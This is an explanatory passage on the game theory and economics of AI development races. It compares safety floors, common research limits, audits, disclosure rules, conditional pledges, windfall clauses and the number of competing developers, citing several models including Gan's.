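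A demanding floor for the specialist raises safety, but the generalist gets all the benefit. Floors for both companies double safety and leave both better off than with no rule. The companies could not have reached that outcome through promises alone. Once the generalist had provided 0.5, the specialist would have stopped at 0.75, because this would have earned it 0.313 instead of 0.25. The generalist would have foreseen this and provided less. The rule lets each company rely on the other, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

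The backfiring result depends on details of the model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, where several downstream firms compete, a safety floor below the level they would choose anyway changes nothing, and a higher floor never makes the provider invest less. The paper attributes the difference to its more detailed treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. It mainly warns that strict floors cut profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. It covers ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes.

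Rival developers differ from either pair. The specialist inherits the generalist's safety work and shares revenue with it, while a rival builds a separate system and competes for the same customers. A first mover could still rely on a rule that binds only its rival if the two developers' safety efforts add together, as they may in research.

### The same floor for rivals

In the earlier shared-good example, where total effort matters, developer A values safety at 20 and developer B at 10. A moves first and, without a rule, commits to spending nothing. The table shows what changes with a floor of 4.

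| Who must spend at least 4 | A's spending | B's spending | Total | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10 | 10 | 46.1 | 13.0 |
| A only | 4 | 6 | 10 | 42.1 | 17.0 |
| B only | 0 | 10 | 10 | 46.1 | 13.0 |
| Both | 16 | 4 | 20 | 43.9 | 26.0 |

A minimum on safety spending, or floor, doubles total safety spending if it applies to both developers but leaves the total unchanged if the same floor applies to only one. If it applies only to A, B cuts its spending by 4. If it applies only to B, A still prefers to leave all the spending to B. When it applies to both, A can no longer spend nothing and B can no longer cut its spending to zero, so A does better by raising total safety to the level it wants. A common floor has this effect if it is just above 3, whereas a floor for either developer alone must be above 6.

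A would oppose the common floor because it lowers A's payoff from 46.1 to 43.9. If B moved first or both chose at once, the floor would not raise total investment, since A already brings the total to 20 in those cases. It would only move 4 units of the cost from A to B.

A minimum requirement for precautions on a developer's own system has to exceed what developers already do to make a difference. In the weakest-link version of the earlier race with fixed budgets, both developers spend two thirds of their budgets on safety when they move in turn. A rule requiring both to spend 80% would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 67% to 80%. Each would still win half the time, so each one's expected payoff would rise from 0.33 to 0.40. A developer that raised its spending to 80% alone would be less likely to win.

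### Safer companies that race faster

That example assumes that developers give up some speed for each unit of safety they add. If they can draw the resources for safety from elsewhere, they may respond to a safety requirement by racing harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, estimates this effect for three companies that divide their computing power among capability research, safety and customers. The companies choose their research shares simultaneously, so the only first mover is whoever imposes the safety requirement.

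The race begins with a model that can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The table shows what happens when every company must give a certain share of its computing power to safety. The last column assumes that a common rule also limits research to the share that maximises the companies' joint payoff.

| Required safety share | Research share the companies choose | Left for customers | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with a common limit on research |
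|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (baseline) | 50% | 45% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 31.1% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The requirement makes everyone safer, but less than it would if the companies didn't speed up in response. In the baseline, a company accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by at least 0.083, on a scale where a 75% chance of catastrophe is 1.39. Competition for the prize accounts for 0.075 of that threshold. Safety work removes some of the hazard that a month of delay would have removed, while the prize for arriving early stays the same, so the companies have less reason to delay.

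Gan measures the offset more directly by making safety research 25% more productive. If the companies kept half their computing power in capability research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead they raise that share to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements he tested, faster racing cancelled 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. This is milder than the risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues' model, where a safer method could raise the overall danger.

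The companies in this model earn nothing from serving customers during the race, so they lose nothing by diverting computing power from that service. A real company that needs the revenue would probably speed up less. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a shared limit on research lowers the chance to 3.8%.

A common limit on capability research works because it applies to every company, so none gains or loses its place in the race. It is far more demanding than any requirement developers have accepted. The best common limit cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power and lengthens the race from 18 months to 69. If governments would tolerate a delay of at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

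### Audits without a speed limit

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord resembles the safety requirement without the limit on research. The signatories agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. They also agreed to appoint an outside auditor or evaluator and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

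As Gan described it that November, the accord was voluntary, carried no penalties and did not address how fast companies develop AI. Its text says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Gan's model predicts that neither the accord nor a law requiring its four steps would slow the race, because each company could still choose its own speed. Audits could lower the risk by improving safety work, though the offset described above applies here too.

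The accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so a second mover setting its safety budget may not learn what the auditors found at its rival.

### Disclosing capability and disclosing safety

Whether publication would help depends on what the developers publish. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, examines the effect of revealing capabilities. Two competitors draw their capabilities at random from a known range and then choose their safety levels simultaneously, so neither moves first. The draft compares races where neither competitor knows either capability, where each knows only its own, and where both know both.

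Two competitors that learn they are far apart in capability have less reason to compete and can be more cautious, but if they learn they are close, they may cut safety to get ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge because, in their model, the slightest advantage guarantees winning the race. Emery and colleagues found that this holds only when the race is highly decisive. When luck matters more, public knowledge is often safer, because most competitors learn that cutting corners would gain them little. Under private knowledge, they can't tell whether the race is close, so they keep taking risks.

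Emery and colleagues also vary how much the overall danger depends on the loser's safety. Giving the loser's safety more weight makes the race more dangerous, both because losers tend to be laggards, which cut more corners, and because each competitor can free-ride on the other's safety investment when both contribute to overall safety.

A regulator considering disclosure rules would want to know how much an early lead matters. If a lead of a few weeks could decide the race, publishing detailed measures of capability could make close rivals neglect safety. But where customers can easily switch to a later model, a front-runner might conclude from the same measures that it can slow down.

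Disclosing safety spending lets a developer act as a first mover. In the earlier fixed-budget race where either system could cause a disaster on its own, a visible commitment by one developer raised the chance of avoiding disaster from 44% to 55%. The first mover spent more on safety because it knew its rival would partly match the increase.

The same disclosure can do harm when one developer's research protects everyone. In the shared-good example, A's visible commitment halves total spending because A leaves the work to B. A rule could avoid this by requiring developers to disclose their precautions but letting them keep planned research budgets private, or by having the developer that cares less announce its research budget first. A safety budget stated in units of computing power may also reveal the size of a training run. Stating it as a share of the developer's computing power reveals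 less.

### "I will if you will"

A first mover can promise to spend on safety only if its rival does, rather than commit to a fixed budget. In the two-by-two example with x = 2, where one developer's effort removes most of the danger, if the first mover simply chooses High, the second mover earns 8 by choosing Low and 7 by choosing High. If the first mover instead pledges to choose High only in return for High, choosing Low earns the second mover 2, so it chooses High and both get 7.

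A pledge can also set a rate at which one developer matches another's safety spending. In the shared-good example, suppose A promises to match B's spending unit for unit. B then has no reason to hold back, because if it spends less, so does A. Both spend 10, for a total of 20. A's payoff is 49.9, compared with 46.1 when it commits to spending nothing, and B's is 20.0, compared with 13.0.

A's threat to spend nothing if B spends nothing is weak, because A would then be better off spending 20 to protect itself. If B expects A to give in, B will spend nothing and collect 30.0. The two-by-two game with x = 2 has the same problem, because a first mover that has seen its rival choose Low gets 5 from choosing High and only 2 from carrying out its threat.

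When x = 7, one developer's effort achieves almost nothing alone, so the first mover would willingly carry out the threat, since Low gives it 2 and High gives it 0. Conditional pledges are therefore self-enforcing when developers would match each other anyway, but the threat needs another source of credibility when developers are tempted to free-ride.

Carrying out a threat to neglect safety would also be harmful, so the developers could use a financial penalty instead. In the game with x = 2, each developer could leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if it chose Low. A deposit of 2 is enough, because Low then yields at most 6 while High yields 7. The deposit also stops the first mover from free-riding, which a pledge by the second mover could not do if the first mover had already committed to Low.

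Either arrangement requires someone to check what the second mover has spent. If the pledge-maker detects cheating with probability p and responds as promised, a second mover that chooses Low expects 8 − 6p, so it does better to choose High if p is above about 17%. If undetected cheating also brought it a commercial advantage worth 5, p would have to be above 55%. Weak verification may therefore deter cheating in a research agreement but not in a close race.

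The check on a rival must cover the right kind of spending and happen before the developer making the pledge has spent its own money. A developer that has already paused for six weeks cannot make those weeks conditional afterwards. A developer could instead pause for two weeks at a time and extend the pause only if an outside evaluator confirmed that its rival was doing its part. Embedded evaluators might be able to confirm this with the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them, if they could see comparable information at both companies. Someone would also have to set a starting date, because if each developer waits for the other, neither will begin.

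Economists disagree about how much one developer could achieve by committing to restraint whether or not its rivals join. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* implies that competitors should slow down if one company convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, and the slower race can leave every company better off. Two of the three economists who wrote the paper work at Harris, a public policy school. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down, ignore a small act of restraint or speed up, depending on how the prize compares with the rest of their business. A pledge that lapses unless the others join would limit the first mover's loss if they speed up.

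According to Gan, a purely voluntary agreement to slow down would probably collapse because each company could improve its chance of winning the prize by secretly going faster than agreed. The companies would have to monitor each other's research as well as safety budgets. An agreement between competitors to slow down may also raise antitrust concerns. Gan suggests keeping standards for safety and the pace of research separate from any agreement on prices or output, though he does not claim that this would settle the legal question.

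### A smaller prize

Developers would have less reason to race if winning brought them less. In Gan's baseline, the prize makes up half of the industry's total value. Reducing the prize to a quarter cuts the companies' research share from 50% to 8.4% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Raising it to three quarters increases the research share to its limit of 95% and the chance of catastrophe to 81%.

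A windfall clause, a promise made in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, would shrink the prize. If the money goes to the losing developers, it also gives them a stake in the winner's safety, and such a stake made the fixed-budget race safer. Developers would have to sign before they knew who would win, because a front-runner that expects to win gains little by signing. Once a company has won, it has little reason to pay unless a court can make it.

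Sharing the prize makes it smaller, which slows the race overall but can make the remaining competitors less willing to match one another's restraint. With three companies and a prize worth a quarter of the industry's value, for example, the prize is worth only as much as each company's other business. Under Gan's condition, rivals then respond to one developer's small act of restraint by speeding up slightly.

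Sharing capability research would remove the contest more completely. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would bring the danger closer for all of them. In Gan's model, they would then slow to the pace that the best common limit would set. He notes that real releases come late, that companies keep some research private and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. His model also includes only the danger from AI systems that escape control, not the danger from people misusing the published findings.

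Liability raises the cost of failure instead of lowering the reward for success. In Choi and colleagues' model, it is the cost a firm bears for a careless release. But no court could collect damages from a company destroyed by the catastrophe it caused, so liability deters smaller accidents better than the worst ones.

### Fewer competitors

Regulators could also reduce the number of companies in the race. In Gan's model, companies put 11% of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95% when there are four or five. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. These figures assume that the number of companies doesn't change the total danger at a given speed. If each additional company adds its own danger, companies may race less hard as their number grows, but the overall risk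 still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Removing a company from this model differs from a merger because the third company's computing power disappears with it and the other two stay level. A merger would leave one company with twice the computing power and perhaps a large lead. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is closer to a merger because firms divide a fixed pool of resources, and having fewer firms also makes that race safer. But Polborn's earlier model suggests that the case for consolidation is weaker if companies already regard a catastrophe as much worse than losing.

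The number of companies also affects whether limits on computing power help. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources make a race among many firms more dangerous, but can make a race among few firms safer by letting them invest in both safety and speed. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety if a regulator had already reduced the number of competitors. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author, told UChicago Harris that policies might limit the number of firms and then support those that remain. Such a policy would deprive consumers of some of the benefits of competition.

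The economists also consider a publicly funded developer that puts safety ahead of speed. Adding a competitor otherwise increases risk in their model, but private companies could respond to this one by becoming more cautious. The government would be the first mover and would have to commit to keeping its own project slow. Companies would have reason to doubt that commitment if the government feared losing a race to another country.
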